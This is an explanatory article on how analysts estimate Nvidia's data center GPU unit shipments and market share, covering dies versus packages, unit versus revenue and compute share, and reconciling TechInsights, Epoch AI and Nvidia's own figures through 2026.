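# Unit shipment estimates for data center GPUs and Nvidia's share of units

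## What counts as a unit and how market share is measured

A graphics processing unit, or GPU, is a chip that performs many simple calculations at the same time. Engineers first built GPUs to draw images, but the same design also suits the arithmetic used in artificial intelligence (AI). Nvidia, an American chip designer, is the largest seller of GPUs for AI. It reported $107.6 billion in data center revenue for the three months to October 25, 2026, but it does not regularly publish how many chips it ships, so analysts, supply-chain trackers and research groups estimate the number. In the best-known estimate, the semiconductor research firm TechInsights estimated that Nvidia shipped 3.76 million data center GPUs in 2023, or about 98 percent of all data center GPUs shipped that year.

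Two correct counts of the same shipments can differ by a factor of two, because "GPU" can mean one piece of silicon or a finished part that contains two. Market shares vary even more, because they also depend on which rival chips the analyst includes and whether the total is measured in chips, dollars or computing power.

### Data center GPUs, gaming GPUs and custom chips

A data center GPU is a graphics processor that its maker sells for use in servers. The category runs from cheap cards for inference (running a trained AI model) to flagship chips such as Nvidia's H100, which cost tens of thousands of dollars. Gaming GPUs share much of the underlying technology but go into personal computers. They cost far less than flagship chips and lack the very fast memory and chip-to-chip links that let thousands of flagship GPUs work on one job.

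Each organization that counts GPUs decides which products to include. The research group Epoch AI, in the *Methodology* for its public database of AI chip sales, excludes gaming GPUs even though some AI practitioners use them. It also rounds sales of the L40, a lower-grade data center GPU from early 2023, down to zero because it lacks information, though it cites one analyst's forecast of $2 billion to $3 billion in L40 sales that year. At an assumed $8,000 a card, that forecast would mean 250,000 to 375,000 units. A count of only flagship AI GPUs therefore leaves out other data center GPUs, which make up a much larger share of units than of dollars.

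The term "AI accelerator" is broader than "data center GPU" and covers any chip that companies build or sell mainly to run AI workloads in data centers. The main alternative to the GPU is the custom chip, or ASIC (application-specific integrated circuit), which a company designs or commissions for its own use. Examples are Amazon's Trainium and Google's Tensor Processing Unit (TPU). Google designs the TPU's overall architecture, and the chip company Broadcom does the physical design, orders the chips from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, and sells the finished TPUs to Google. A count of data center GPUs excludes all of these custom chips.

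Each generation of Nvidia's products has a flagship, usually a mid-life upgrade, and sometimes weaker versions for China that comply with US export rules. The shipping dates below come from Epoch AI, except Rubin's, which Nvidia gave on its August 2026 earnings call.

| Generation | Data center GPU | First shipped |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ampere | A100 | June 2020 |
| Ampere | A800 (China) | October 2022 |
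| Hopper | H100, H800 (China) | Late 2022 |
| Hopper | H20 (China) | February 2024 |
| Hopper | H200 | 2024 |
| Blackwell | B200 | Late 2024 |
| Blackwell | B300, or Blackwell Ultra | Mid-2025 |
| Rubin | Rubin GPU, in Vera Rubin systems | August 2026 |

A unit count for any one year usually mixes chips of very different price and power, because generations overlap. Nvidia still sold Hopper chips in late 2025, a year after the first Blackwell shipments.

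### Dies, packages, servers and racks

A die is one piece of silicon cut from a wafer. A package is the finished part that a customer buys, with one or more dies mounted beside their memory. An H100 package holds one large GPU die, so the two counts are the same for Hopper. A Blackwell package holds two, so from that generation on, a unit count is ambiguous unless it specifies dies or packages.

Most Blackwell GPUs reach customers inside the NVL72, a rack-sized system. One NVL72 contains 72 Blackwell packages, each with two GPU dies, and 36 of Nvidia's Grace CPUs, which do not belong in a GPU count. The same delivery can therefore be counted as one rack, 72 GPUs or 144 GPUs. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive at the time, counted dies when he said in late 2025 that the company had shipped six million Blackwell GPUs, which Epoch AI converts to three million packages. The package is the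 more useful unit for comparisons because prices are set per package.

Some trackers count AI servers, meaning servers that contain accelerators, usually several. A common H100 server holds eight GPUs, so 72 H100s fill nine servers, while 72 Blackwell packages can fit in one rack. Converting a server count into a chip count therefore requires knowing the mix of systems, which changed as customers moved from Hopper to Blackwell. Unit counts derived from revenue can also be wrong, because analysts sometimes quote a price for the GB200 "superchip", which joins two Blackwell packages to a Grace CPU. Dividing revenue by that figure as if it were the price of one GPU would cut the unit count roughly in half.

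### What Nvidia discloses

Nvidia reports its sales in dollars rather than units. For the quarter that ended on January 25, 2026, its *Q4FY26 CFO Commentary* listed data center revenue of $62.3 billion, made up of $51.3 billion for compute and $11.0 billion for networking, which covers the cables, switches and other parts that connect chips. It listed gaming revenue separately, at $3.7 billion. The split between compute and networking matters for shipment estimates because dividing total data center revenue by a GPU price would have overstated the number of chips that quarter by about 21 percent, compared with using compute revenue alone.

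The split between compute and networking revenue has since become harder to get. With its results for the quarter to April 26, Nvidia (2026) began sorting data center revenue by type of customer. "Hyperscale" covers the public clouds and the largest consumer internet companies, and "ACIE" stands for AI clouds, industrial and enterprise. That release still listed compute, at $60.4 billion, and networking, at $14.8 billion. Three months later, the revenue table in Nvidia's *CFO Commentary on Second Quarter Fiscal 2027 Results* divided $89.0 billion of data center revenue into $48.7 billion for hyperscale and $40.3 billion for ACIE, with no line for compute or networking.

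An outsider can still estimate the split between compute and networking revenue. On Nvidia's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026), the chief financial officer, Colette Kress, said that networking revenue had grown 18 percent from the previous quarter. If her figure covers the same products as the old networking line, networking revenue was roughly $17.5 billion and compute revenue roughly $71.5 billion. This split is inferred from a spoken remark, whereas a year earlier Nvidia reported it in a table.

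Even Nvidia's compute revenue includes more than GPUs. According to Epoch AI, it also includes CPUs, some interconnects, cloud services and software, with software and cloud accounting for about $2 billion of roughly $100 billion in 2024. CPUs are growing in importance, and Kress put revenue from the Grace CPU at more than $5 billion over the previous twelve months. Nvidia also sells some GPUs inside complete servers, so the price includes the rest of the machine.

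Nvidia's revenue per GPU can be much higher than the price of a GPU. For a planned data center campus in Ohio that OpenAI will lease, Nvidia expects each generation of equipment to include about 1.5 million GPUs and bring in $150 billion to $200 billion in revenue. That is $100,000 to $133,000 per GPU, which makes sense only if the revenue covers whole systems, including their processors and networking.

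Outsiders can estimate unit shipments in three ways. They can divide Nvidia's compute revenue by an estimated average price per GPU. They can estimate how many packages could have been made with the available supply of high-bandwidth memory and of CoWoS, TSMC's advanced packaging process. Or they can use the chip counts that Nvidia occasionally states.

Those statements rarely match a reporting period. Kress also said on the August call that Amazon's cloud business, AWS, would deploy an additional 2 million GPUs between that quarter and the second quarter of fiscal 2029. This figure is a plan, and it can help check future totals but doesn't show how many chips ship in any one year.

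In Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, the database that the *Methodology* documents, the upper bound of most 90 percent confidence intervals is about twice the lower bound. Epoch AI has the most confidence in its Nvidia figures and the least in those for Amazon's Trainium. Any market share that includes custom chips is subject to this uncertainty, because calculating it requires a figure for every rival as well as for Nvidia.

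### Unit share, revenue share and compute share

Unit share is a vendor's shipped chips divided by all chips shipped in the category. Revenue share is the vendor's sales in dollars divided by all sales in the category. The two are linked by the average selling price, which is revenue divided by units shipped. A vendor's revenue equals its units times its average price, and the market's revenue equals all units times the market's average price. Dividing the first by the second gives

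revenue share = unit share × (vendor's average selling price ÷ market's average selling price)

Suppose a market of 100 chips in which one vendor sells 50 at $40,000 each and its rivals sell the other 50 at $10,000 each. The vendor has 50 percent of units but 80 percent of revenue, or $2 million of $2.5 million. The formula gives the same result, since the vendor's price is 1.6 times the market average of $25,000, and 50 percent times 1.6 is 80 percent. The average in the denominator includes the vendor's own sales. Using the rivals' price there would give a ratio of four and an impossible revenue share of 200 percent.

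The identity can also be used to test published figures. A unit share and a revenue share for the same category together imply a ratio between the vendor's average price and the market's, and the reader can check whether that ratio is plausible. When the unit share is very high, the ratio cannot be much above 1. A vendor with 98 percent of units cannot have an average price more than about 2 percent above the market's, because its own chips make up nearly all of the market.

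Compute share is a vendor's share of the total computing power shipped, usually measured in H100-equivalents. Epoch AI calculates these by dividing a chip's peak 8-bit operations per second by the H100's, then multiplying by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 has a ratio of about 2.3, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The formula for compute share is the same as for revenue share, with computing power per chip in place of price.

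The H100-equivalent accounts for the difference between small and large chips, which a unit count ignores, but it is still based on rated specifications. A chip that spends much of its time waiting for data from memory performs below its rating, and Epoch AI calls the H100-equivalent an imperfect proxy for reasons like this.

The invented market can also show how the choice of category affects the measures. Suppose each of the vendor's chips counts as two H100s and each rival chip counts as one. The category is then widened to include 100 small chips from other companies, each priced at $1,000 and counted as a fifth of an H100.

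| Invented market | Vendor's unit share | Revenue share | Compute share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 large chips | 50% | 80% | 67% |
| The same, plus 100 small chips | 25% | 77% | 59% |

Widening a category to include many low-priced products can halve a vendor's unit share while barely changing its revenue share, even if the vendor has lost no sales. Unit share is the measure most sensitive to what is counted in the category, so it helps to check the definition before the percentage.

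Including custom chips in the total also distorts revenue share. Nvidia's gross margin, the part of revenue left after the direct cost of its products, was 75 percent in the quarter to July 2026, so customers paid about four dollars for every dollar of direct cost. When Google buys TPUs for its own data centers, the price includes Broadcom's margin but no markup by Google. Two chips with the same production cost and performance could therefore count for quite different amounts of revenue. Nvidia's lead is larger in revenue than in units partly because its chips are better and partly because its prices include a markup that companies don't charge themselves for their own chips.

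### Shipment dates and the fiscal calendar

Each method counts chips at a different point in the supply chain. TSMC finishes packaging a chip before Nvidia ships it, and Nvidia may hold stock in between. A supply-based count can therefore exceed a revenue-based count when inventory is growing, as in the quarter to July 2026, when Nvidia's inventory rose from $25.8 billion to $31.6 billion as it prepared to launch Vera Rubin.

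Nvidia generally books revenue when control of the goods passes to the buyer, at or near shipment. The buyer is often a manufacturer such as Dell or Supermicro, which still has to build the server and sell it. The data center then has to install and power it. Epoch AI aims to count chips that have been delivered and are ready to install, even if they aren't running yet. Orders are placed before shipment, and in August Kress spoke of large purchases that Nvidia would ship over several quarters.

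Nvidia's fiscal year ends in late January and is numbered by the year in which it ends, so fiscal 2026 ran from late January 2025 to January 25, 2026, a few weeks later than calendar 2025. Epoch AI converts fiscal quarters to calendar quarters by assuming that sales ran at a constant rate within each fiscal quarter. Applying the same assumption to Nvidia's quarterly revenue table gives data center revenue of about $187 billion for calendar 2025, compared with $193.7 billion for fiscal 2026. Using the fiscal 2026 figure for calendar 2025 therefore overstates revenue by about 4 percent, because revenue was much higher in January 2026 than in January 2025. The fourth quarter of fiscal 2027 also has an extra week, which gives it about 8 percent more selling time than a usual quarter.

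Misreading a fiscal-quarter label causes a much larger error. TechPowerUp reprinted Nvidia's November 2026 press release on the third quarter of fiscal 2027 under the title *NVIDIA Reports Q3 2026 Earnings of $115.8 Billion* (2026). The $115.8 billion is revenue, not earnings, and Nvidia uses "Q3 fiscal 2026" in its own tables for the quarter a year earlier, when revenue was $57.0 billion.

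## TechInsights' count for 2023: 3.76 million GPUs and 98 percent of units

TechInsights' figures became public in June 2024, when the trade site HPCwire reported on the firm's study and other outlets repeated the numbers. TechInsights has not publicly explained its method. The most detailed news report, Wallstreetcn's *NVIDIA's GPU shipment volume last year was exposed* (2024), gives units and revenue for two years. In the table, "all vendors" means Nvidia, AMD and Intel, and the shares and averages are calculated from the other rows.

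| | 2022 | 2023 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nvidia data center GPUs | 2.64 million | 3.76 million |
| All vendors' data center GPUs | About 2.67 million | 3.85 million |
| Nvidia's unit share | 98.9% | 97.7% |
| Nvidia's data center GPU revenue | $10.9 billion | $36.2 billion |
| Revenue per Nvidia GPU | $4,100 | $9,600 |

TechInsights rounded Nvidia's 2023 unit share to 98 percent and also put its revenue share at 98 percent. Nvidia's units grew by 42 percent that year while its revenue more than tripled, so revenue per GPU more than doubled.

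TechInsights' revenue figures are easier to check than its unit figures, because Nvidia published no unit total for 2023. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia reported compute revenue of $11.3 billion for the fiscal year to January 2023 and $38.9 billion for the year after. TechInsights' figures are slightly lower in both years, as one would expect because Nvidia's fiscal year ends later. The research firm Omdia estimated $34 billion for 2023, according to TechPowerUp.

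### AMD's and Intel's shipments

Subtracting Nvidia's GPUs from the 2023 total leaves 90,000 for AMD and Intel combined. But Wallstreetcn also reported that AMD shipped around 500,000 units and Intel 400,000, which together are ten times that remainder. If those figures were right, Nvidia's share would have been 81 percent.

Shipments of 50,000 and 40,000 would fit exactly, so somebody probably added a zero to both numbers. This is an inference, since neither TechInsights nor HPCwire appears to have issued a correction. A contributor to the Beyond3D forum thread *NVIDIA discussion [2024]* (2024) noticed the same problem within days and suspected that the estimate was just public revenue divided by a guessed average price.

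AMD's revenue supports the smaller number. Fierce Electronics' *AMD bets on Data Center, AI growth after soft near-term forecast* quoted AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, as saying data center GPU revenue had exceeded the company's $400 million expectation in the fourth quarter of 2023. AMD (2024) described that quarter's Instinct GPU sales as a record. Even four quarters at $400 million would total $1.6 billion, or only $3,200 per GPU if AMD shipped 500,000, whereas Epoch AI estimates that AMD's older flagship, the MI250X, sold for $8,000 to $12,000. At $10,000 each, 50,000 GPUs would bring in $500 million, which is much more consistent with one quarter above $400 million and three weaker ones.

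CRN's *Google Was The Third Biggest Data Center Processor Supplier Last Year* reported TechInsights' estimate, from a wider count of data center accelerators, that all designers other than Nvidia and Google shipped a total of 500,000 chips in 2023. That total includes AMD, Intel and Amazon, so by this count too, AMD and Intel together can't have shipped 900,000.

Several outlets passed the error on or added new ones. Zuhair, in *NVIDIA's Data Center GPUs Shipments Reached Almost 4 Million in 2023*, printed the 500,000 and 400,000 figures alongside the 3.85 million total. TweakTown calculated that AMD and Intel had shipped 710,000 units, although the two totals in its own paragraph differ by 90,000. It also presented Nvidia's 98 percent revenue share as a consequence of its unit share, but revenue share also depends on prices.

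Morales's *Nvidia shipped 3.76M data center GPUs in 2023* put "98% revenue share" in the headline but cited only unit shipments as evidence. The headline was correct, since TechInsights did report that revenue share. Data Center Dynamics' *Nvidia data center GPU shipments totaled 3.76m in 2023* (2024) followed the unit count with Nvidia's companywide revenue of $60.9 billion, which included gaming and networking. Dividing that revenue by 3.76 million gives $16,200 per GPU, which is about 68 percent too high.

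### Flagship chips and cheaper cards

TechInsights' average of $9,600 per GPU is far below the price of an H100, which Morales put at over $30,000. Most of the 3.76 million units must therefore have been older or cheaper products. If one million of them were H100s at $30,000 each, those would account for $30 billion, leaving $6.2 billion for the other 2.76 million GPUs, or about $2,250 each.

Nvidia sold many data center cards in that price range. The Next Platform, a site that covers data center hardware, examined the product mix in early 2024 using a model by Wells Fargo analyst Aaron Rakers. The model includes every GPU sold into data centers, whether for AI, video encoding or virtual reality. The site expected low-end cards to start at about $1,500. It concluded that cheaper cards make up most of Nvidia's unit shipments, while chips with high-bandwidth memory, such as the A100 and H100,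 bring in most of the revenue. In what it called a "wild guess", the site estimated that those high-end chips made up about a quarter of Nvidia's units in 2022 and would make up about a third by 2027.

The Wells Fargo model also gives some support to TechInsights' market share. The Next Platform says Nvidia made more than 95 percent of data center GPUs in each of the previous four years. However, the site's forecasts from the same model were much too low. It expected annual data center GPU sales to pass $100 billion in 2028, but Nvidia's compute revenue alone reached $102.3 billion in the fiscal year to January 2025.

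A count of flagship chips alone gives a much lower total for 2023. The rows for that year in Epoch AI's database, which uses revenue and estimated prices, add up to about 1.29 million Nvidia chips:

| Nvidia chip | Epoch AI's estimate for 2023 |
| --- | --- |
| H100 | 889,000 |
| A100 | 193,000 |
| H800 (China) | 116,000 |
| A800 (China) | 93,000 |
| Total | 1.29 million |

That is 34 percent of TechInsights' count. If both estimates are right, Nvidia also shipped almost 2.5 million lower-end data center GPUs in 2023.

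Whether both can be right depends heavily on the price of an H100. At $30,000 for each H100 and H800 and $12,000 for each A100 and A800, the flagships in the table would account for $33.6 billion of TechInsights' $36.2 billion. The remaining cards would have sold for about $1,050 on average, which is below the lowest price The Next Platform expected. At $25,000 for each H100 and H800, the average for the remaining cards rises to about $3,100, which is plausible.

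Epoch AI assigns nearly all of Nvidia's compute revenue to flagship chips, so its flagship count is too high if cheaper cards earned a substantial part of that revenue. A somewhat smaller number of H100s would leave enough revenue to account for TechInsights' other cards. The two estimates are compatible in scope, but they can't be added or subtracted with much precision.

Three estimates of Nvidia's 2022 unit shipments use similar revenue but differ by a factor of four, depending on the assumed product mix. In an earlier article, The Next Platform started from about $10.5 billion of data center compute revenue in the year to January 2023, close to TechInsights' $10.9 billion for 2022. It assumed that Nvidia sold about 840,000 plug-in cards at around $5,000 each and calculated that another 356,000 GPUs went into larger server systems. The total is about 1.2 million GPUs, less than half of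 TechInsights' 2.64 million. A reader, Mike Bruzzone of Camp Marketing, commented that the number was 5 million a year, assuming Nvidia earned only $2,389 per card.

The mix of chips also affects how much power the total implies. An MIT article on the environmental impact of generative AI, reprinted in Electricity and Control (2025), cites TechInsights' 3.85 million GPUs as evidence of the industry's growth. If all of them were H100s, rated at 700 watts each, they could draw 2.7 gigawatts. The 1.29 million flagship chips in Epoch AI's rows have a combined rating of about 0.8 gigawatts. The cheaper cards would add to that, but the amount depends on which ones Nvidia sold.

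### Why unit share and revenue share were both 98 percent

If Nvidia's $36.2 billion was 98 percent of the market's revenue, AMD and Intel earned about $740 million between them. That is about $8,200 for each of their 90,000 GPUs, fairly close to Nvidia's average of $9,600. Because 98 percent is a rounded figure, the rivals' average could have been anywhere from about $6,100 to $10,300.

With a unit share this high, prices hardly affect the revenue share. Nvidia's revenue share would have been 98.8 percent if AMD and Intel had charged half Nvidia's average price, and 95.4 percent if they had charged twice Nvidia's average price. The match between the unit and revenue shares is therefore weak evidence that the companies sold comparable products at comparable prices.

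Nvidia's average combines expensive H100s with large numbers of cheap cards, while AMD's main products were flagships. Without the cheap cards, Nvidia's share of units would still be about 93 percent, assuming that all 90,000 rival GPUs were flagships and that Nvidia shipped the 1.29 million that Epoch AI estimates. Nvidia would therefore still dominate GPU shipments, but its total would be well below 3.76 million.

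### Google's TPUs and other custom chips

The 98 percent figure is a share of GPUs only, so it leaves out Google's TPUs and Amazon's AI chips. James Sanders, the TechInsights analyst quoted in press coverage of the study, saw "a lot of action outside of GPUs, especially with Google's TPUs", according to TweakTown, and attributed it to the limited supply and high prices of Nvidia's chips. He also thought it somewhat inevitable that the AI industry would diversify away from Nvidia. Discussing the cloud companies' own chips, he told CRN that Google had become the third-largest supplier of data center semiconductors "without selling a single chip".

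The report behind that remark covered a wider market. According to CRN, TechInsights estimated that in 2023 Nvidia shipped 3.8 million GPUs, Google shipped 2 million TPUs, and everyone else shipped 500,000 accelerators. Nvidia's share of those 6.3 million chips is about 60 percent rather than 98 percent, almost entirely because the total includes custom chips.

The number of TPUs is uncertain. The 2023 rows in Epoch AI's database add up to about 1.02 million, roughly half of TechInsights' figure. Of Nvidia and Google's combined units, Nvidia had 65 percent on TechInsights' figures and 56 percent on Epoch AI's. These shares are closer than the counts because TechInsights includes more of Nvidia's cheap cards and also more TPUs. Most of the TPUs in Epoch AI's count were the v5e, a small chip that Google uses for inference and that counts as about a fifth of an H100. Measured in H100-equivalents,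 Nvidia's share on Epoch AI's figures is 85 percent.

Revenue comparisons with Google also require an assumed price for its TPUs. According to CRN, TechInsights applied what it considered a fair market price after looking at Broadcom's custom-chip revenue and how Google uses its TPUs. On that basis, Nvidia earned a little more than half of all data center processor revenue in 2023. That total includes ordinary CPUs, so the revenue share isn't directly comparable to the 60 percent of accelerator units.

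TechSpot also reported, from the same research, that Google had the largest installed base of AI accelerators in 2023. This is compatible with Nvidia's lead in shipments because an installed base includes chips from earlier years, and because Nvidia's GPUs were spread among many customers while Google kept its TPUs for itself.

### TechInsights' estimate of a $17.7 billion market

Another TechInsights publication, *Data-Center AI Chip Market*, is much harder to reconcile with the GPU count. Its short public summary put the 2023 market for data center AI chips at $17.7 billion, with Nvidia at 65 percent, Intel at 22 percent, AMD at 11 percent and all other companies combined at less than 3 percent. The summary doesn't define an AI chip or explain how TechInsights measured the market.

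Those percentages imply about $11.5 billion for Nvidia, less than a third of the $36.2 billion in the GPU study, and $3.9 billion for Intel. Pat Gelsinger, then Intel's chief executive, expected only a little over $500 million from accelerators in the second half of 2024, according to Wallstreetcn, so Intel's GPUs and Gaudi AI chips cannot have earned close to $3.9 billion in 2023. TechInsights may have included CPUs that run AI workloads, which would explain Intel's high share.

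A wider definition can't explain the low figure for Nvidia, however, because adding CPUs to a market doesn't reduce the revenue from GPUs. TechInsights may have counted only part of Nvidia's data center GPU sales as AI chips. It may also have used figures from an earlier period, since $11.5 billion is close to the $11.3 billion of compute revenue that Nvidia reported for the fiscal year to January 2023. Both explanations are guesses. The small share for other companies also suggests that the summary leaves out TPUs, which cost Google about $2.9 billion in 2023, according to Epoch AI's estimates.

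Nvidia's 60 percent share of accelerators is compatible with its 98 percent share of GPUs because the accelerator count adds other identifiable chips to roughly the same Nvidia total. Neither share can be reconciled with the 65 percent share in this way, and a market worth $17.7 billion would be smaller than the compute revenue Nvidia reported.

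## How many H100, H200 and Blackwell GPUs Nvidia has shipped

Nvidia published no unit total for 2023, but at a company conference in Washington on October 28, 2025, Jensen Huang said it had shipped 4 million Hopper GPUs over that generation's entire life and 6 million Blackwell GPUs in roughly Blackwell's first four quarters of production. Both figures exclude China, according to the transcript, *NVIDIA at GTC October* (2025). CRN's *7 Big Nvidia Products, Partnerships And Takeaways From GTC DC 2025* (2025) also reported from the event that Hopper had brought in $100 billion in revenue and that Nvidia forecast sales of 20 million Blackwell and Rubin GPUs by the end of 2026.

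### Six million dies, three million packages

Huang counted each Blackwell die as a GPU and noted in the keynote that each package contains two. His 6 million Blackwell GPUs are therefore 3 million packages, and the forecast of 20 million GPUs is 10 million packages. His figure of 4 million Hopper GPUs already counts packages, so the forecast is 2.5 times Hopper's total when both are measured in packages, rather than five times.

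Nvidia's revenue supports this reading. The company earned $111.0 billion from compute between February and October 2025, after earning $11 billion from Blackwell in the previous quarter. Even if all the compute revenue in those nine months came from Blackwell, the combined $122 billion would average only about $20,000 per package across 6 million packages, less than the price of the older H100. Across 3 million packages, the average would be at most about $41,000, which is plausible.

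Some news reports missed the distinction. TrendForce's *NVIDIA Dismisses AI Bubble Concerns, Reportedly Projects $500B in GPU Sales* (2025) gave the figure as 6 million "units" and compared 20 million of the new GPUs with 4 million Hoppers. CRN's article says Nvidia shipped four billion Hoppers, an obvious error for four million.

Nvidia has also changed how it counts GPUs. In May 2025 it equated nearly 1,000 NVL72 racks with 72,000 Blackwell GPUs, as DIGITIMES reported, so it was counting packages. By October it was counting dies, and it called its planned Rubin rack the NVL144 for the 144 dies it would hold. Nvidia called the rack Vera Rubin NVL72 when it announced in November 2026 that the rack had shipped. The new name suggests that Nvidia has gone back to counting packages, in which case its GPU figures from 2026 shouldn't be halved.

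Huang also forecast $500 billion in revenue from Blackwell and Rubin. Nvidia later clarified that this covers 2025 and 2026 combined and includes networking, according to Wccftech. The forecast works out to $50,000 per package, but that isn't a GPU price because it includes networking revenue.

Nvidia doesn't appear to have published a newer cumulative count. In March 2026 it updated the forecast in dollars, putting revenue from 2025 through 2027 at $1 trillion or more. Nvidia's *Q1 2027 Earnings Call* (2026) gives unit figures only for individual customers. AWS plans to add more than 1 million Blackwell and Rubin GPUs starting in 2026, and a Google cloud service could support up to 960,000 Rubin GPUs. Neither figure is a count of GPUs shipped.

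### Epoch AI's revenue method

Huang gave one total per generation, as of one date. To estimate shipments by quarter and by chip, Epoch AI takes Nvidia's quarterly compute revenue and subtracts the 1 to 5 percent it attributes to software and cloud services. It splits the rest among chips, mostly using what Nvidia's executives say about the product mix when they report earnings. For example, they said Blackwell made up nearly 70 percent of data center compute revenue in the quarter ending in April 2025. Epoch AI then divides each chip's revenue by a range of prices to get a range of units.

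In the spring of 2025, Nvidia sold $4.6 billion of H20s, the weakened Hopper chip for China. At $10,000 to $13,000 each, that is between 354,000 and 460,000 chips.

| Chip | Period | Epoch AI's price range |
| --- | --- | --- |
| H100 and H200 | 2022–2023 | $27,000–$35,000 |
| H100 and H200 | 2024 | $25,000–$32,000 |
| H100 and H200 | 2025 | $22,000–$30,000 |
| H20 | 2024 | $10,000–$15,000 |
| H20 | 2025 | $10,000–$13,000 |
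| B200, in GB200 systems | All years | $33,000–$42,000 |
| B300, in GB300 systems | All years | $38,000–$49,000 |

Blackwell prices are harder to establish because most customers buy whole racks. The research firm SemiAnalysis put the price of a GB200 NVL72 rack at $3.2 million to $3.5 million, or $44,000 to $49,000 per GPU. The bank HSBC put it at $2.6 million, or $36,000 per GPU. Epoch AI's range is lower than SemiAnalysis's because Nvidia books part of the rack's price as networking revenue and other companies supply some of the parts.

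Epoch AI adds 10 to 20 percent to the price for the B300, mainly because the chip has about 100 gigabytes more memory. At $15 a gigabyte, the extra memory costs Nvidia $1,500, which would add $6,000 to the price at a gross margin of 75 percent.

Nvidia never reported the H200 and H100 separately, so there is no reliable count of H200s alone. Epoch AI groups the two chips for this reason and because their specifications are similar. The main difference is that the H200 has 141 gigabytes of memory and the H100 has 80, which Epoch AI estimates could add about $4,000 to the H200's price. At least one analyst expected the H200 to make up most Hopper sales from the second half of 2024.

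Leaving out the L40 inflates the H100 total because revenue from L40 cards stays in the model. If the forecast of $2 billion to $3 billion in L40 sales for 2023 was right, the model overestimates H100 shipments by roughly 65,000 to 100,000 units.

### How the model compares with Nvidia's count

Nvidia's figures for Hopper, $100 billion for 4 million GPUs, imply an average price of $25,000. Epoch AI's allocation of compute revenue gives Hopper about $126 billion, again excluding China. At $25,000 each, that would be 5 million GPUs, which Huang is unlikely to have rounded down to 4 million. At $30,000 each, it would be 4.2 million, so Epoch AI considers an average near $30,000 more likely.

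That leaves a difference of $26 billion in revenue. Rounding could explain part of it, as could server parts, software and L40 cards that the model counts as Hopper revenue. Epoch AI doubts that L40 sales came close to $20 billion, and suggests it may have assigned too little revenue to the A100 and Blackwell.

Epoch AI's full model puts shipments through October 2025 at 4.3 million H100s and H200s and 2.54 million Blackwell packages, of which 1.6 million are B200s and 940,000 are B300s. The Hopper estimate is within 8 percent of Nvidia's figure of 4 million, but the two are not fully independent, because Epoch AI raised the Hopper prices it assumed for 2024 and 2025 partly to fit Huang's statement.

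The Blackwell estimate is a better test, and it is about 15 percent below Nvidia's 3 million. Rounding can't account for the gap, since 2.54 million packages contain about 5.1 million dies and Huang said 6 million. Epoch AI offers three possible reasons:

- It may have assigned some Blackwell revenue to Hopper.
- Nvidia may have sold more of the cheaper Blackwell versions than the model assumes.
- The assumed Blackwell prices may be too high in general.

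The first reason probably explains less than half of the gap. Moving the revenue from the 300,000 excess Hoppers to Blackwell would add about 200,000 packages, and the model is 460,000 short. Lower prices could explain the rest. At the midpoints of Epoch AI's price ranges, its Blackwell count implies about $100 billion in revenue. Spread over 3 million packages, that is about $33,000 each, which is at the bottom of the range for the B200 and well below the range for the B300.

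Leaving out China matters more for Hopper than for Blackwell. Reuters reported that analysts estimated Nvidia shipped about 1 million H20s in 2024, and sales in spring 2025 add roughly 400,000. Including the H800s sold in 2023, the worldwide Hopper total through October 2025 was probably about 5.5 million. Huang's 4 million would then be less than three-quarters of that total.

### Counting from packaging capacity

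A count can also start from TSMC's factories instead of Nvidia's accounts. In CoWoS packaging, TSMC attaches GPU dies and memory to a large silicon wafer and then cuts the wafer into packages. The calculation is

GPUs = CoWoS wafers × packages per wafer × yield

where yield is the fraction of packages that work. A video in Huang's keynote gave the number of packages: one wafer carries 32 Blackwell dies and 128 stacks of memory, enough for 16 packages with two dies and eight stacks each. At an assumed yield of 95 percent, 1,000 wafers would therefore produce 15,200 Blackwell GPUs.

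The number of wafers is less certain, because TSMC doesn't publish its packaging capacity. Epoch AI's dataset on chip components uses trade-press estimates of 35,000 to 40,000 wafers a month at the end of 2024 and 65,000 to 75,000 a year later. If capacity grew steadily, TSMC could have processed roughly 400,000 wafers in the first eight months of 2025, when it would have packaged most of the Blackwells that Nvidia had shipped by October.

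Three million Blackwell packages would have needed about 188,000 of those wafers, before losses. Six million would have needed 375,000, leaving almost no capacity for Hopper or for chips from AMD, Google and Amazon. Packaging supply therefore also supports the lower figure.

Estimates based on wafer supply can't give a precise count, because an analyst still has to estimate Nvidia's share of the wafers. Epoch AI's dataset doesn't solve this problem, because Epoch calculates wafer use from revenue-based chip counts.

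Another source of error is the lag between a chip entering packaging and Nvidia selling it, which Epoch AI assumes is about eight weeks, with a plausible range of six to ten. Capacity was growing so fast that using the wafers from the month of sale instead would have overstated shipments by about 10 percent in mid-2025.

Some chips also stay in stock much longer. Reuters reported that Nvidia had about 700,000 H200s in stock at the end of 2025, probably intended for China once the US government allowed the exports. Few had reached China by the following summer. Nvidia's *Q2 FY2027 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026) put H200 sales there at less than 1 percent of data center revenue in the quarter to July. At $22,000 each, that is at most about 40,000 chips.

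### Shipments after October 2025

For the following nine months, a rough GPU count is compute revenue divided by Epoch AI's price range for the B300, which had become the main Blackwell chip. The July quarter's revenue is an estimate, inferred earlier from Kress's remark about networking.

| Quarter ending | Compute revenue | Blackwell packages, if all revenue came from B300s |
| --- | --- | --- |
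| January 2026 | $51.3 billion | 1.05–1.35 million |
| April 2026 | $60.4 billion | 1.23–1.59 million |
| July 2026 | About $71.5 billion | 1.46–1.88 million |
| Total | About $183 billion | 3.74–4.82 million |

Revenue from CPUs, software and the last Hoppers makes these figures too high, while sales of the cheaper B200 make them too low. Adding them to the 3 million packages Nvidia had already shipped gives an estimated total of roughly 7 to 8 million Blackwell packages by late July 2026. At the July quarter's pace, Nvidia would reach 9 to 11 million packages, including Rubin, by the end of the year, close to its own forecast of 10 million.

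### JP Morgan's forecast

JP Morgan expected a much faster switch to Rubin. Its 2025 forecast had Nvidia shipping 5.2 million Blackwell GPUs that year, followed by 1.8 million Blackwell and 5.7 million Rubin GPUs in 2026. The forecast became public through a post on X, which TweakTown's *NVIDIA expected to ship 5.2M Blackwell GPUs in 2025, 1.8M in 2026* (2025) reported.

JP Morgan's forecast for 2025 was more than 40 percent too high if it counted packages and almost 30 percent too low if it counted dies. Nvidia's shipments for the calendar year come to roughly 3.6 million packages, based on its figure of 3 million, minus about 200,000 from late 2024, plus about 800,000 for November and December. The bank may also have counted chips when TSMC packaged them, which would make its figure somewhat higher than shipments.

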